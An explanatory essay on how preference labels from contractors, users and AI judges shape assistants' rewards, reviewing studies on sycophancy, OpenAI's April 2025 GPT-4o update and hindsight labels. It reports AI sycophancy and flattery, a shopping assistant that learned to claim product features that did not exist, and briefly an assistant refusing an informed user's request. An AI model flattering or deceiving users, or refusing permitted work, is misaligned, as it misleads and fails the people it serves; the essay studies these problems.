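A company can test a contractor by including a pair with a known right answer, but it can't do this with a user, because she writes her own requests. It also can't easily ask her to label the same pair twice. In *Users as Annotators*, Cai and Li (2025) propose generating the two responses with two models, one stronger than the other. An attentive user should choose the stronger model's response more often, while someone who clicks at random should choose each about equally often.

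They write the chance that a user picks model A's response as

$$P(\text{picks A}) = \tfrac{1}{2} + \eta\,(p - \tfrac{1}{2})$$

where $p$ is the share of people in general who would prefer A's response, and $\eta$ is the user's attentiveness, from 0 to 1. The formula describes someone who judges carefully a fraction $\eta$ of the time and tosses a coin for the rest. The same formula holds across all of a user's requests if $p$ stands for the average.

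Suppose a user has picked A in 60 per cent of many votes. She may be fully attentive and A only a little better, since $p = 0.6$ and $\eta = 1$ give 0.6. Or A may be better every time and she may be careful in only one vote out of five, since $p = 1$ and $\eta = 0.2$ also give 0.6. More votes from her would make the 60 per cent more precise, but they wouldn't show which explanation is right. Votes from other users wouldn't either, because doubling A's lead and halving everybody's attentiveness would produce the same data.

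Cai and Li therefore need another source for $p$. For most of their analysis they assume that its average is known and the same for every user, and they suggest estimating it from a few tens of requests labelled by engineers or language experts. The company would then be using third-party labels to help decide which first-party labels to keep. A sample that small also gives an imprecise estimate. If experts prefer A in 30 cases out of 50, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 46 to 74 per cent because of sampling error alone. A user who picks A 60 per cent of the time is fully attentive if the true share is 60 per cent, but only half attentive if it is 70 per cent.

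With $p$ fixed, an algorithm called expectation-maximization alternates between estimating how attentive each user probably is and re-estimating how attentiveness varies across users. The company then keeps labels only from users above a chosen level of attentiveness. Cai and Li report that this filtering improved the models they trained. But the method needs a fair number of votes from each user, and ChatGPT shows its users two responses only occasionally. Someone who votes by tossing a coin will pick A at least 60 times out of 100 in about 3 per cent of cases, but at least 12 times out of 20 in about 25 per cent.

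The model also treats inattention as the only reason to depart from the majority. Suppose most people like model A's confident answers, and the tenant, who once regretted acting on one, carefully chooses B's cautious answers about half the time. Her votes would look random, and the company would discard them. When users' requests differ, Cai and Li suggest grouping the users or accounting for what they ask about. That would help if people like her form a group that the company can recognize.

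### Whether users prefer to be agreed with

Attentive users might still share a preference for answers that agree with them. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a study from Meta, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) looked for this preference in three public sets of comparison labels. The first two are HH-RLHF, which contains labels from Anthropic's crowdworkers, and the votes from Chatbot Arena. The third, Community Alignment, was designed for studying diverse values and contains choices among four responses by annotators in five countries.

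An AI grader rated each response on a seven-step scale, from strongly challenging the user's claim to explicitly endorsing it. On two sets of test cases, the grader matched human judgments of whether agreement was inappropriate about 92 and 93 per cent of the time. The gap in the table is the share of comparisons in which the preferred response was more agreeable, minus the share in which it was less agreeable.

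| Dataset | Preferred response more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

Some of this preference for agreement is harmless, because people are often right and a good answer will then agree with them. For valid factual claims, the gap was about 14 points in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. Even so, a reward model trained on many such cases could learn to reward agreement in general.

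The cases where the user is wrong are more worrying. On invalid claims about moral or interpersonal matters (say, that it was fine to read a partner's messages), the gap was +23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment. This difference does not necessarily mean that people want to be told they are right, or that annotators with no stake in the matter are more sensible.

The data don't support that conclusion, because the datasets differ in much more than the rater's role. Visitors to Chatbot Arena bring their own claims, which may be wrong in different ways from the claims in Community Alignment. The response pairs differ too. Arena usually compares two different models, and the more agreeable one may also write better or know more, so a vote for it isn't necessarily a vote for agreement. In Community Alignment, Bhattacharjee and colleagues paired the chosen response with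 each of the other three, and in 70 per cent of these pairs the two were equally agreeable. The instructions also varied. Some of the paper's figures may be imprecise, because it reports them for any slice with more than 100 comparisons.

The overall figures give another reason for doubt. In pairs where the responses differed in agreeableness, raters preferred the more agreeable response 59 per cent of the time both in Chatbot Arena, where they are real users, and in HH-RLHF, where they are crowdworkers playing users. The figure for Community Alignment was 52 per cent. As the stakes of the user's claim go from low to high, however, the gap rises from 7.8 to 16.3 points in Chatbot Arena and falls from 12.5 to 2.9 in HH-RLHF. Perhaps people with something to lose want more reassurance, but this comparison has the same problems. To isolate the rater's role, researchers would have to show the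 same pairs to the people who asked and to outsiders.

### OpenAI's April 2025 update

Making users' approval part of the reward can have bad results, as OpenAI learned from an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later.

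According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a ChatGPT update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users rate one response at a time, so these aren't comparison labels, but they do come from the person who asked. OpenAI believed that the update's changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It thought user feedback had probably made the sycophancy worse, because users sometimes favour more agreeable answers. OpenAI called this an early assessment. The update also changed how ChatGPT used memory and recent data, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the ratings contributed.

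The tests before release had the same weakness. OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users and looked at their ratings, their choices between two responses, and how much they used the model. These users seemed to like the update. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and relied on the users' reactions instead. A model that has learned to win approval by flattery will do better on a test that measures approval.

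Users' reactions also helped alert OpenAI to the problem within two days of the release, so the feedback was useful once the company examined it for signs of trouble. In its first post about the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. That would help with users who feel misled a week later, but not with the tenant who never found out that she had given too much notice and paid a month's rent she didn't owe.

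### What flattering advice does to people who like it

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured both how much people liked flattering advice and how it affected them. Their three experiments had 2,405 participants, all in the United States. In the most realistic experiment, 800 people each recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers set up one version of the chatbot to endorse what the participant had done and another to disapprove of it.

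On seven-point scales, people who talked to the endorsing version rated themselves about one point more in the right and were half a point less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated its responses about half a point higher in quality, trusted it more, and were more inclined to use it again. Each participant talked to only one version, so nobody compared the two, but training on these quality ratings would still have pushed the assistant towards endorsement.

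In another experiment, participants imagined being in a dispute where an online community had judged them to be in the wrong. They read a reply that the researchers attributed either to a person or to an AI system. They rated the reply lower when they thought it came from AI, but it changed their judgment just as much. An assistant may therefore still sway users who distrust it.

The study mostly measured harm to people other than the participants. An apology chiefly benefits the person who receives it, and Cheng and colleagues didn't follow participants to see whether those who made up were better off. In the live conversations, nobody established who had been at fault, so some participants who became more certain may have been right. The researchers also left out a neutral version of the chatbot because people tended to read neutral answers as approval, so some of the difference may come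 from the disapproving version making people doubt themselves.

### Ratings of conversations that may disempower

Evidence from ordinary use supports the same conclusion. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 500,000 conversations with Claude that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers used an AI classifier to look for conversations that could lead people to believe something false, hand their moral judgments to the assistant, or let it make a personal decision or write a personal message for them. They call this disempowerment potential because a transcript rarely shows what the person did next. In a separate sample of 1.5 million conversations, the most common severe form appeared in fewer than one in 1,000.

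Conversations with moderate or severe potential of any of these three kinds received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than conversations in general. The pattern was consistent across subjects, so it wasn't just because people rate chats about relationships more highly than chats about coding.

In a few conversations, the transcript showed that harm had probably happened. Some users had adopted false beliefs, and most still held them. Their conversations received more thumbs-up ratings than average. Others had sent messages that the assistant wrote for them, for instance to a former partner, and had come back with remarks such as "it wasn't me". Conversations in which users had acted in ways that didn't fit their values received much lower ratings than average. The classifier often relied on regret as one sign of these cases, so the low ratings partly reflect how the cases were selected.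 Still, the contrast suggests that users give lower ratings for harm only when they notice it.

The ratings applied to whole conversations, so a user may give a thumbs-up for a useful list in a chat that also misleads them. Sharma and colleagues also couldn't know how users would have rated a different answer at the same point.

They then tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless responses. They sampled 32 responses to each of 360 artificial prompts written to invite disempowering answers, and had the reward model choose the best response to each prompt. Its choices neither raised nor lowered the rate of disempowering responses by much, so it didn't reproduce the clear preference in users' ratings or correct for it.

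### Labels given after the outcome

If users misjudge answers partly because they rate them too early, a developer could ask them again later. For the tenant, this might mean waiting a year. By then the company may have replaced the model, and the people who reply may be those with complaints.

In *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation), Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) simulate the outcome instead. In their main test, an assistant advises a shopper choosing among three products, such as televisions. The assistant can see all the features, but the shopper has to ask about them. The shopper needs a particular feature, such as 8K resolution, and buys one product or none. Buying nothing has a utility of 0, and buying a product without the required feature has a utility of −1. For a suitable product, utility is the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid,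 so paying $1,000 when a suitable one was available for $800 scores 0.8.

A larger language model played both the shopper and the rater during training. For immediate labels, it compared two conversations right after the shopper had decided. For hindsight labels, it was told whether the chosen product met the requirement before it compared them. Training on hindsight labels raised both the shopper's satisfaction and utility. Training on immediate labels also raised satisfaction, but utility fell below zero because the assistant learned to claim features that the products lacked.

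An assistant can improve an immediate label by raising the shopper's expectations, even though this doesn't change the television. It can't improve a hindsight label this way, because the simulation works out the result without using the assistant's claims. Liang and colleagues argue that this removes the incentive to mislead even if the simulation is inaccurate, since its mistakes don't depend on the assistant's answer.

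They then had 200 people use assistants trained by the two methods. Participants rated the service twice, once after deciding whether to buy and once after buyers had learned whether the product met the requirement.

| | Assistant trained on immediate labels | Assistant trained on hindsight labels |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction just after deciding, from 1 to 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
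| Average utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A developer who collected only the first rating would have thought the two assistants equally good.

But the shopping task is much simpler than most requests. The researchers assigned each participant's requirements, so they knew what each person wanted, and a single fact settled whether a purchase was a mistake. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not be enough when consequences unfold over several stages. To simulate the tenant's outcome, a developer would have to invent a lease, a landlord and the months after she moved out.

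Even an accurate simulation could give the wrong result if raters only pick a winner. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that A is better than B by 1 for the four in five tenants whose leases allow them to leave, and worse by 50 for the fifth. If each rater sees one simulated outcome, 80 per cent will correctly say that A turned out better. The reward model will score A higher, even though A is worse by 9.2 on average. To avoid this, the developer could show each rater many outcomes at once or ask how much better the winner was. Waiting for real outcomes wouldn't help, because most of the tenants who took A's advice would report, truthfully, that it had worked out well.

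### Whether users' choices should count anyway

Even if a developer finds that tenants who prefer answers like A do tend to end up in debt, there is an argument for training on their labels that doesn't require them to be good judges of their own interests. The tenant has the right to decide how much to risk to leave a flat. If a company ignores her choice because its experts would have chosen better, it replaces her values with theirs. Kahneman's experiments weakened a different defence of consumer sovereignty, which held that people generally know what is good for them.

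Sharma and colleagues take a similar view of assistants. They regard values as "inherently personal" and something each person has to discover, so an assistant that substitutes its own value judgments risks disempowering the user, even when the intent is good. Training only on what a company considers beneficial could produce such an assistant, which might refuse to draft a move-out notice for a tenant who has read her lease and knows what leaving will cost.

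The reply is that a choice expresses someone's values only if she knows what she is choosing. A tenant who picks A because she thinks she can leave without owing anything has not decided that leaving is worth four months' rent. Sharma and colleagues' own definition supports this reply, because under it people are disempowered if their beliefs about their situation are inaccurate, even when they act on their own values. By that standard, a shopper who highly rates an assistant that lied about a television has not exercised much autonomy, and a developer can leave out his label without disrespecting him.

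A company could abuse this reply by calling any inconvenient choice misinformed. The reply is safest when limited to errors of fact that the user would acknowledge on seeing the evidence, such as the missing break clause. A tenant who knows the cost and leaves anyway to nurse her father has made no such error, so her label should stand as a record of what she wants.

Flattery is harder to classify. Someone who asks an assistant about a quarrel may know he wants comfort rather than a verdict, and choose the answer that takes his side. Sharma and colleagues say that deferring to an assistant isn't disempowering in itself, and allow that the high ratings may reflect a lasting wish to defer. But participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments often described the flattering version as "objective" or "fair". Those participants had not knowingly chosen comfort, because they thought they were getting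 an honest opinion.

The tenant has no authority over the answers other people get, so a company can respect her choice by letting her change her own assistant instead of using that choice to train everyone's. In its first post about the GPT-4o update, OpenAI pointed to custom instructions and promised a choice of default personalities. A tenant who wants finished drafts without warnings could ask for them. The company would still have to decide what the assistant does for people who never change the settings.

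## Labels from AI judges

An AI judge can compare responses A and B in seconds, which is much faster than asking every tenant to label her own answers, and it costs a small fraction of what contractors charge. Like a contractor, though, it hasn't seen the tenant's lease, so its label is a third-party label, and the developer needs to find out how often it picks the response that is better for the tenant.

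### How a judge produces a label

The judge receives a text called a prompt. The developer writes the fixed parts, and a program fills in the parts that change from case to case. For the tenant's question, the prompt would contain her message, the two responses, and instructions for comparing them. The instructions may be a list of principles or a set of scoring criteria, called a rubric. Some developers add a profile of the user, such as a summary of her earlier conversations. The judge continues the prompt, as any language model does, and the program extracts the judge's choice from the continuation.

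An AI judge's simplest output is the letter A or B, but developers can also ask for intermediate steps. In *Large Language Models can Accurately Predict Searcher Preferences*, Thomas, Spielman and colleagues (2024) had a judge consider what a searcher probably wanted, score a web page on how well it matched this and how trustworthy it was, and then give an overall score.

The order of the responses can affect the judge's choice, so researchers usually shuffle them. Shuffling stops a judge that tends to pick the first response from favouring one assistant across thousands of pairs. It doesn't improve the label on the tenant's pair, because the judge may still have picked the response it chose for its position.

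A profile or a rubric can change the label without adding any information about the lease. The judge might pick A if the profile described a tenant who likes finished drafts, and would probably pick B if the rubric prohibited legal answers from assuming facts the user hasn't given.

### Where the judge's standard comes from

An AI judge gets part of its standard from its training text. That text probably includes many accounts of people who left a flat early and ended up owing rent, which would help the judge recognize the risk in A. Thomas and colleagues at Microsoft think their model probably picked up its notion of a good web page this way, though they have no clear evidence for it.

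Earlier human labels also influence an AI judge's labels, because the judge is usually an assistant that developers have already trained on people's preferences. If the contractors who gave those preferences liked finished drafts, the judge may rate finished drafts higher too. Training on its labels can then lead a new assistant to produce them, even though no contractor has read that assistant's responses.

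The rubric's author supplies the rest of the judgment. *Constitutional AI* gives several reasons for relying on written principles, including that people can read a short list of them and that a developer who changes the objective doesn't have to collect new human labels. A housing charity could read such a list and object to it, which it couldn't easily do with the habits of 40 contractors who label responses. But the author has to write each principle for all users at once, without knowing which of them have a break clause in their lease.

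Anthropic used AI labels only for harmlessness. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) extended the comparison to helpfulness and summarization, and found that training on AI labels worked about as well as training on human ones. Training improved the assistant even when the judge was an exact copy of the starting model. Another version used the judge's scores directly, without a reward model. Developers have since used AI judges for much more than comparison labels, such as evaluating finished models and scoring responses against rubrics during training, as Lambert describes.

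Matching human labels is a limited achievement for an AI judge if the humans are contractors or crowdworkers. A judge that reproduced the contractor's choices perfectly would save money, but it would also repeat all his mistakes about what is good for the tenant.

### Agreement with other outsiders

Researchers often validate an AI judge by comparing it with people who are also guessing about the user. Shoaeinaeini and colleagues had AI judges predict which of two assistants a simulated user would find more satisfying, and hired annotators online to check 175 of the pairs. Two annotators read each pair and applied the judges' criteria. They could also answer that the two assistants were about the same.

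| Who agreed | All ratings | Ratings with a clear winner |
|---|---|---|
| A judge and an annotator | 59.0% | 76.3% |
| Two annotators | 47.4% | 65.1% |

Ties account for some of the disagreement in the first column. Annotators called a tie in 22 per cent of their ratings, while one judge did so for 0.6 per cent of pairs and the other for 7.4 per cent. The two annotators agreed with each other and disagreed with a judge in fewer than 5 per cent of pairs.

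Shoaeinaeini and colleagues conclude that the judges are reliable proxies for human observers, which is reasonable where there is a clear winner. But their results can't show that the judges were right about the users, because the users were simulated and had no satisfaction to predict.

Real users wouldn't solve the problem unless the researchers asked them. Suppose annotators tend to choose the warmer reply, each doing so independently with probability $q$, and a judge chooses the warmer reply every time. The judge then agrees with an annotator with probability $q$, while two annotators agree with probability $q^2 + (1-q)^2$. The difference is

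$$q - \left[q^2 + (1-q)^2\right] = (2q-1)(1-q)$$

which is positive whenever $q$ is between one half and 1. If $q$ is 0.763, the judge agrees with annotators 76.3 per cent of the time and they agree with one another 63.8 per cent of the time, close to the 65.1 per cent in the table. The calculation doesn't mention what the users preferred. They could have wanted the warmer reply every time or never, and the agreement rates would be the same.

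An AI judge can agree with people more often than they agree with one another just by consistently making the choice people usually make. An accurate judge might produce the same agreement rates.

Giving the judge a profile of the user doesn't remove this difficulty. In *Behaviorally Grounded User Profiles from the Wild for Personalized Alignment*, Li, Zhong and Kamalloo (2026) built user profiles from posts on the social network Bluesky and gave a judge a profile to use when scoring answers. The judge's scores closely matched human ratings, but the posts were anonymized, so the human raters are very unlikely to have been the people in the profiles.

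### Choosing a judge by what searchers said

Search companies usually pay outsiders to label results, but those outsiders may all misunderstand searchers in the same way. For example, someone who types a company's name may just want its website. If labellers don't realize this, the search engine won't learn to put the site first. Thomas and colleagues avoided this problem by starting with labels from the searchers themselves.

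Microsoft instead collected a relatively small set of careful labels from real searchers, tested different models and prompts, and kept the combination whose labels best matched theirs. That AI judge could then label results on a large scale.

The researchers first tested the idea on TREC-Robust 2004, a public test collection. The people who labelled its documents had also written the topics, so they were gold judges, though their needs were invented. An in-house version of GPT-4 labelled 3,000 pairs of topics and documents under 32 prompts, made by switching five features on or off. Its agreement with the original labels, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.20 to 0.64. In an earlier study, crowdworkers who re-judged part of the collection had reached 0.24 to 0.52, and workers in a supervised laboratory had reached 0.58.

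Asking the judge to score topic and trustworthiness separately raised kappa by 0.21 on average. Telling it that it was a search quality rater lowered kappa by 0.04, and asking it to simulate five raters lowered it by 0.13. Five human raters are normally more reliable than one, but the five simulated opinions all come from the same model.

Small changes in wording also mattered. The researchers rewrote their best prompt 42 times, trying to keep the task the same, and kappa ranged from 0.50 to 0.72. The original prompt, which used the labels "highly relevant", "relevant" and "not relevant", scored 0.64. A version that used great match, some match and no match scored 0.72. Such differences are hard to predict from reading the prompts, so a developer who writes one reasonable prompt and never tests it could easily get a much worse judge than the same model can provide.

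The top score among 42 prompts can overstate how good that prompt is, because some of its lead may be luck. To check, the researchers randomly split the documents in half 1,000 times, each time choosing the best prompt on one half and testing it on the other. The chosen prompt beat the original 989 times.

GPT-4 also made a systematic error with the best of the original prompts. It labelled 44 per cent of the documents irrelevant, compared with 33 per cent for the people who wrote the topics. The topic writers agreed with 94 per cent of its "relevant" labels but only 68 per cent of its "irrelevant" ones.

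### The results at Bing

At Bing, Microsoft's search engine, employees and contractors rated results during their ordinary searches, and members of the public sent feedback. They tagged results as good, neutral or bad at or near the time they needed them. This produced about 2.5 million pairs in which the searcher preferred one result, covering about ten languages and fifty countries. A labeller was right about a pair if it scored the preferred result higher.

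| Who labelled | Accuracy, compared with typical crowdworkers | Cost, compared with typical crowdworkers |
|---|---|---|
| The best crowdworkers, trained and closely supervised | +19% | 5 times |
| Microsoft employees, mostly specialists in measuring search quality | +24% | 8 times |
| GPT-4, with the best prompt | +28% | One-twentieth |

Microsoft published only these relative figures. For example, if typical crowdworkers judged 60 pairs in 100 correctly, employees would judge about 74 correctly and GPT-4 about 77. GPT-4 was more accurate than every group of human labellers in the comparison, though its lead over employees was small. When Microsoft retrained part of its search engine on the new labels, results improved as much in one step as they usually did in about six months.

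This is good evidence that an AI judge can predict what people want better than other people can. But the result depends on the judge having enough information. Microsoft's test cases included a description of what the searcher needed, and Thomas and colleagues expect less accurate labels without one. For the tenant, a useful description would say that she wants to leave in March and that her lease has no break clause. The developer would have to get this information from her.

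The searchers' labels also have limits. Thomas and colleagues acknowledge that a misleading caption or an unreliable page can sway a searcher. Someone looking for a company's website knows at once whether she has found it, but the tenant may not know for months whether an answer was good. If the tenant and others like her labelled A as good, a developer following Microsoft's method would select a judge that picks A.

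The team regards web search as an easy case because the model learned from web text and doesn't need private information about the searcher. GPT-4 is now an old model, and Microsoft has had to build harder sets of searchers' labels as judges improved. Public collections can't be updated this way, and by 2025 one of them was already no longer adequate for testing the best search systems.

### Predicting one person's choices

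AI judges have done less well when the right answer depends on who is asking. In *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?*, Dong, Hu and Collier (2024) gave language models descriptions of people and compared the models' judgments with those people's own preferences. They found low agreement, which they attributed largely to descriptions that contained too little information.

The models then stated how certain they were. When their certainty was high, they were right about 80 per cent of the time. Human outsiders who did the same task were about as accurate as the models overall, but less accurate on the cases where the models were highly certain.

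A developer could therefore use an AI judge's stated certainty as a filter, keeping the confident labels and asking the user about the rest. Human confidence would be a poor filter, going by the couples who predicted each other's answers. An AI judge may still be wrongly confident when a question looks easier than it is. For example, it might report high certainty that the tenant would want the finished notice because nothing in her message suggests that a document is missing.

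A person's earlier choices may be more informative than a description of that person. He, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *PERSONAJUDGE*, recruited 32 trained annotators to compare responses from Anthropic's public dataset for helpfulness, harmlessness or both. Each annotator judged 100 pairs per task and could choose A, B or neutral. The researchers showed an AI judge up to eight of an annotator's choices and had it predict 60 others. Some examples included the annotator's spoken explanation, recorded while the annotator watched a replay of the session.

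Random guessing would be right a third of the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly predicted 48.2 per cent of the harmlessness choices with no examples and 58.1 per cent with eight examples and explanations, the largest gain in the study. On helpfulness, the same setup raised accuracy from 50.0 to 55.8 per cent. Adding records of what annotators had clicked on and for how long often made predictions worse.

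But the judges did not significantly outperform a rule that always predicts each annotator's most common label, such as "neutral". Averaged over setups, the judges scored 1.9 points lower than the rule on harmlessness and 4.2 points higher on helpfulness.

He et al. do have some evidence that the judges learned about individuals. Examples from the annotator whose choices were being predicted improved predictions by 2.8 points for harmlessness and 4.4 for helpfulness, compared with examples from other annotators. When an annotator had disagreed with the majority, the judges predicted that annotator's exact choice about 36 or 37 per cent of the time. Predicting the majority's choice would never be right in these cases, but random guessing would be right a third of the time.

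Newer models might do better, since the study used models from 2024 and early 2025. It is unclear how much better anyone could do, because the annotators didn't repeat their judgments, and people often change theirs within days, as the ChatGPT users did. The annotators were also judging someone else's conversation, so a perfect score would have meant predicting third-party labels.

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested judges and reward models on pairs of responses written to differ in how well they suited one user. A language model wrote one response to satisfy a rubric of what that user wanted and the other to avoid satisfying it. The best judge, Gemini 3 Flash, picked the suitable response 75.94 per cent of the time in its best subject area, where guessing would give 50 per cent.

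The judges normally saw no profile, so they must have relied on qualities that would suit most people. Ma and colleagues suggest that personal rubrics overlap with general ideas of a good answer. Their human annotators also rated the suitable responses 0.4 to 0.7 points higher for helpfulness on a five-point scale, which would help a judge that knew nothing about the user. The users did not choose between the responses themselves, so the test measures agreement with a rubric about the users.

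### Deciding which facts about a user matter

A judge given more facts about the user has the further difficulty of deciding which ones should affect the answer. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, Zhang, Liu and August (2026) took facts about 47 people from a public collection of chatbot conversations and paired them with new requests. Three annotators and five language models then decided whether the fact was relevant in each of 3,969 pairs.

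Each annotator marked about 20 per cent of the facts as relevant, while the models marked 40 to 60 per cent. A smaller model that the researchers later retrained had the same tendency. It counted a user's creativity as relevant to a simple factual question because the answer could connect to creative processes.

The models agreed more with one another (an average kappa of 0.60) than the annotators did (0.43), but their agreement with the annotators was only 0.30. A developer who checked each model only against the other four would have missed this low agreement with the annotators.

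Zhang and colleagues' annotators were outsiders too, so the study can't establish which facts the users would have wanted an assistant to consider. Some of the gap may also come from the instructions, which counted a fact as relevant if it would affect the response in any way. A model could apply that rule more literally than a person would. Still, the ChatGPT users who compared answers to their own questions slightly preferred the ones without personal facts, which is a reason to favor the annotators' judgments.

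The same annotators then compared ordinary responses with personalized ones, which used the relevant facts. They rated 54.6 per cent of the personalized responses no better than the ordinary ones. All five models rated the personalized responses higher than the annotators did, and the highest correlation between a model's ratings and the annotators' was about 0.37.

Several of the models gave higher scores to responses that openly mentioned a fact about the user, such as by opening with "Given your interest in machine learning". The annotators' ratings showed almost no such difference. Models that wrote this way more often also tended to score it higher as judges, with a correlation of 0.90 across only five models. A developer who uses one model both to write and to judge responses might therefore reinforce its habits. If the tenant were a nurse, such a judge might give a higher score to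 a draft notice that mentioned her shifts than to a plain question about her lease.

Training on the annotators' decisions reduced the problem. A majority of annotators agreed with about 27 per cent of the facts the smaller model marked as relevant before training, and with 61 per cent afterwards. To bring the model closer to users rather than to these annotators, the developer would need labels from users, as Microsoft had from its searchers.

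### A rubric that rewards agreement

A judge may also apply its rubric correctly and still teach the assistant something harmful. Bhattacharjee and colleagues, who found a mostly modest preference for agreement in human labels, tested this separately for AI judges. They searched 3,602 values from an earlier study of real conversations for ones likely to make a judge favour sycophantic responses, and chose 20, including supportiveness, empathy and social harmony.

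Claude Opus wrote a rubric for each value. The researchers' request didn't mention sycophancy, but some of the rubrics treated the value as agreeing with the user. The rubric for social harmony rewarded responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". Each value also had a second rubric that suppressed it by rewarding its opposite.

The researchers then trained Llama 3.2 3B, a small language model, separately under each of the 40 rubrics. For each request, the judge scored a group of the model's responses. How hard training pushed toward response $i$ depended on its advantage,

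$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where $r_i$ is its score, $\mu$ is the average score in the group and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are. Suppose four responses to the tenant score 7, 7, 7 and 8. The last one has an advantage of 1.73, and it would have the same advantage if the scores were 2, 2, 2 and 10. When responses are otherwise equal, a rubric that slightly favours the agreeable one can therefore push the assistant as hard as a rubric that strongly favours it.

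After 1,000 training steps, the researchers tested each version on about 3,300 messages written to invite agreement.

| Rubric used in training | Inappropriate agreement |
|---|---|
| Emphasized the value | 39.88% |
| Neutral | 37.89% |
| Suppressed the value | 36.93% |

The emphasized rubrics produced 2.95 points more inappropriate agreement than the suppressed ones, and they produced more for all 20 values. The difference was largest for supportiveness, at 5.98 points. The average gap was 0.34 points after 10 steps and 1.66 after 500, so it was still growing late in training.

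About two of the 2.95 points separate the emphasized rubrics from the neutral one. The neutral rubric led to inappropriate agreement in nearly 38 per cent of cases, so these values explain only a small part of the problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also chose the values because they expected them to have this effect. When they tried 20 random values, the differences went in both directions. They used one small model and one training method, and they say the result does not estimate how common or large the effect is in assistants that people use.

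It does show that a rubric can reward agreement even if nobody asked for it. A developer can catch some of these problems by reading the rubric with a particular user in mind. If the tenant had written that she was sure she could leave, the social harmony rubric would favour response A, because B questions what she said.

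## How errors about other people enter the reward, and how to correct them

Contractors, users and AI judges make mistakes for different reasons, but their labels all take the same form, a choice between response A and response B. A mistake ends up in the reward unless other labels cancel it.

### A label as a noisy choice

Let $\hat g$ be the rater's estimate of how much more the user would gain from A than from B. Let $t$ be whatever else draws the rater toward A, such as a liking for finished drafts or a wish to please whoever checks the work. Finally, let $e$ be a momentary slip, which is as likely to favour one response as the other. The rater picks A when

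$$\hat g + t + e > 0$$

The estimate is the user's actual gain $g$ plus the rater's error about it, $b$. If the slips follow a logistic distribution, which is bell-shaped like the normal one, the chance of picking A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(g + b + t)$$

This is the Bradley-Terry formula, with $g + b + t$ in place of the difference in scores. A reward model fitted to many such labels therefore learns the sum, and it can't separate the user's gain from the other two terms from these labels alone.

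Suppose B is better for the user by 1, so $g$ is −1. Contractors overrate A by 0.8 because they assume leases have break clauses, and their liking for finished drafts adds 0.7. The sum is +0.5, so 62 per cent of them pick A and the reward model scores A higher. Chance would typically move the observed share by about 5 points with 100 labels but only half a point with 10,000, so collecting more labels would make the developer much surer of a figure that favours the wrong response.

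The slips average out in that they don't change which response scores higher, but they do shrink the difference between the scores. If tiredness doubled the size of contractors' slips, 56 per cent would pick A and the difference would fall from 0.5 to 0.25. Contractors' differing tastes can also cancel out, if about as many like short answers as long ones.

Developers often collect only one label per pair, so most errors that average out do so across pairs. Errors caused by a contractor's bad mood can average out this way because they aren't tied to any particular feature of the text. But the reward model predicts labels from the text, so it learns any error that regularly occurs with some feature of it. If contractors share a liking for finished drafts, that liking can affect the label whenever one response contains a draft, and the reward model may then favor drafts in response to questions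 about visas or divorce.

Better instructions can remove some shared errors, such as a false belief about leases in general. Thomas and colleagues mention that Google gives its search raters more than 170 pages of guidelines.

### The tenant's question in numbers

Suppose many tenants ask whether they may leave early, all in the same words. For the 60 per cent whose leases allow it, A is better than B by 1. For the other 40 per cent, A is worse by 4. (These invented numbers are milder than the earlier ones, in which the loss was 50.) A's average gain is

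$$0.6 \times 1 - 0.4 \times 4 = -1.0$$

The assistant can't see the leases, so it can't give A only to the tenants A would help. If it has to give everyone the same response, B is better.

If a share $p$ of raters picks A over B, the Bradley-Terry score difference that best fits their labels is $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. This difference depends heavily on who labels and when.

| Who labels | Share picking A | Score of A minus score of B |
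|---|---|---|
| Tenants, on reading the responses | 80% | +1.39 |
| Tenants, after the outcome | 60% | +0.41 |
| Contractors who weigh the stakes | 10% | −2.20 |

Some tenants pick A when they read it, even though their leases don't allow them to leave. Labels collected in hindsight, like those in the experiments with shoppers, remove this error. But A still scores higher, because each comparison counts once regardless of how much is at stake, and the 60 small gains outnumber the 40 large losses.

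The contractors know less about each tenant, but they get the right answer here because they consider what would happen on average to people who send this message. Their score difference of −2.20 reflects only how many of them agreed. If the instructions had told them to pick the response that would suit most tenants, nine in ten might have picked A with the same knowledge, giving a score difference of +2.20.

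If a developer pools the labels, the result depends on the mixture. When half the labels come from contractors and half from tenants who labelled after the outcome, 35 per cent favour A and the difference in reward is −0.62. Once tenants supply more than four-fifths of the labels, A scores higher. The developer may have chosen the proportion based on what the labels cost.

### Hidden context and the Borda count

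*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses "hidden context" to mean information that affects people's labels but that the reward model doesn't receive. The tenant's lease is hidden context, and so are a contractor's tastes and identity. A reward model has to give each response one score, so it has to combine the labels of people in different circumstances, and the paper works out how it does this.

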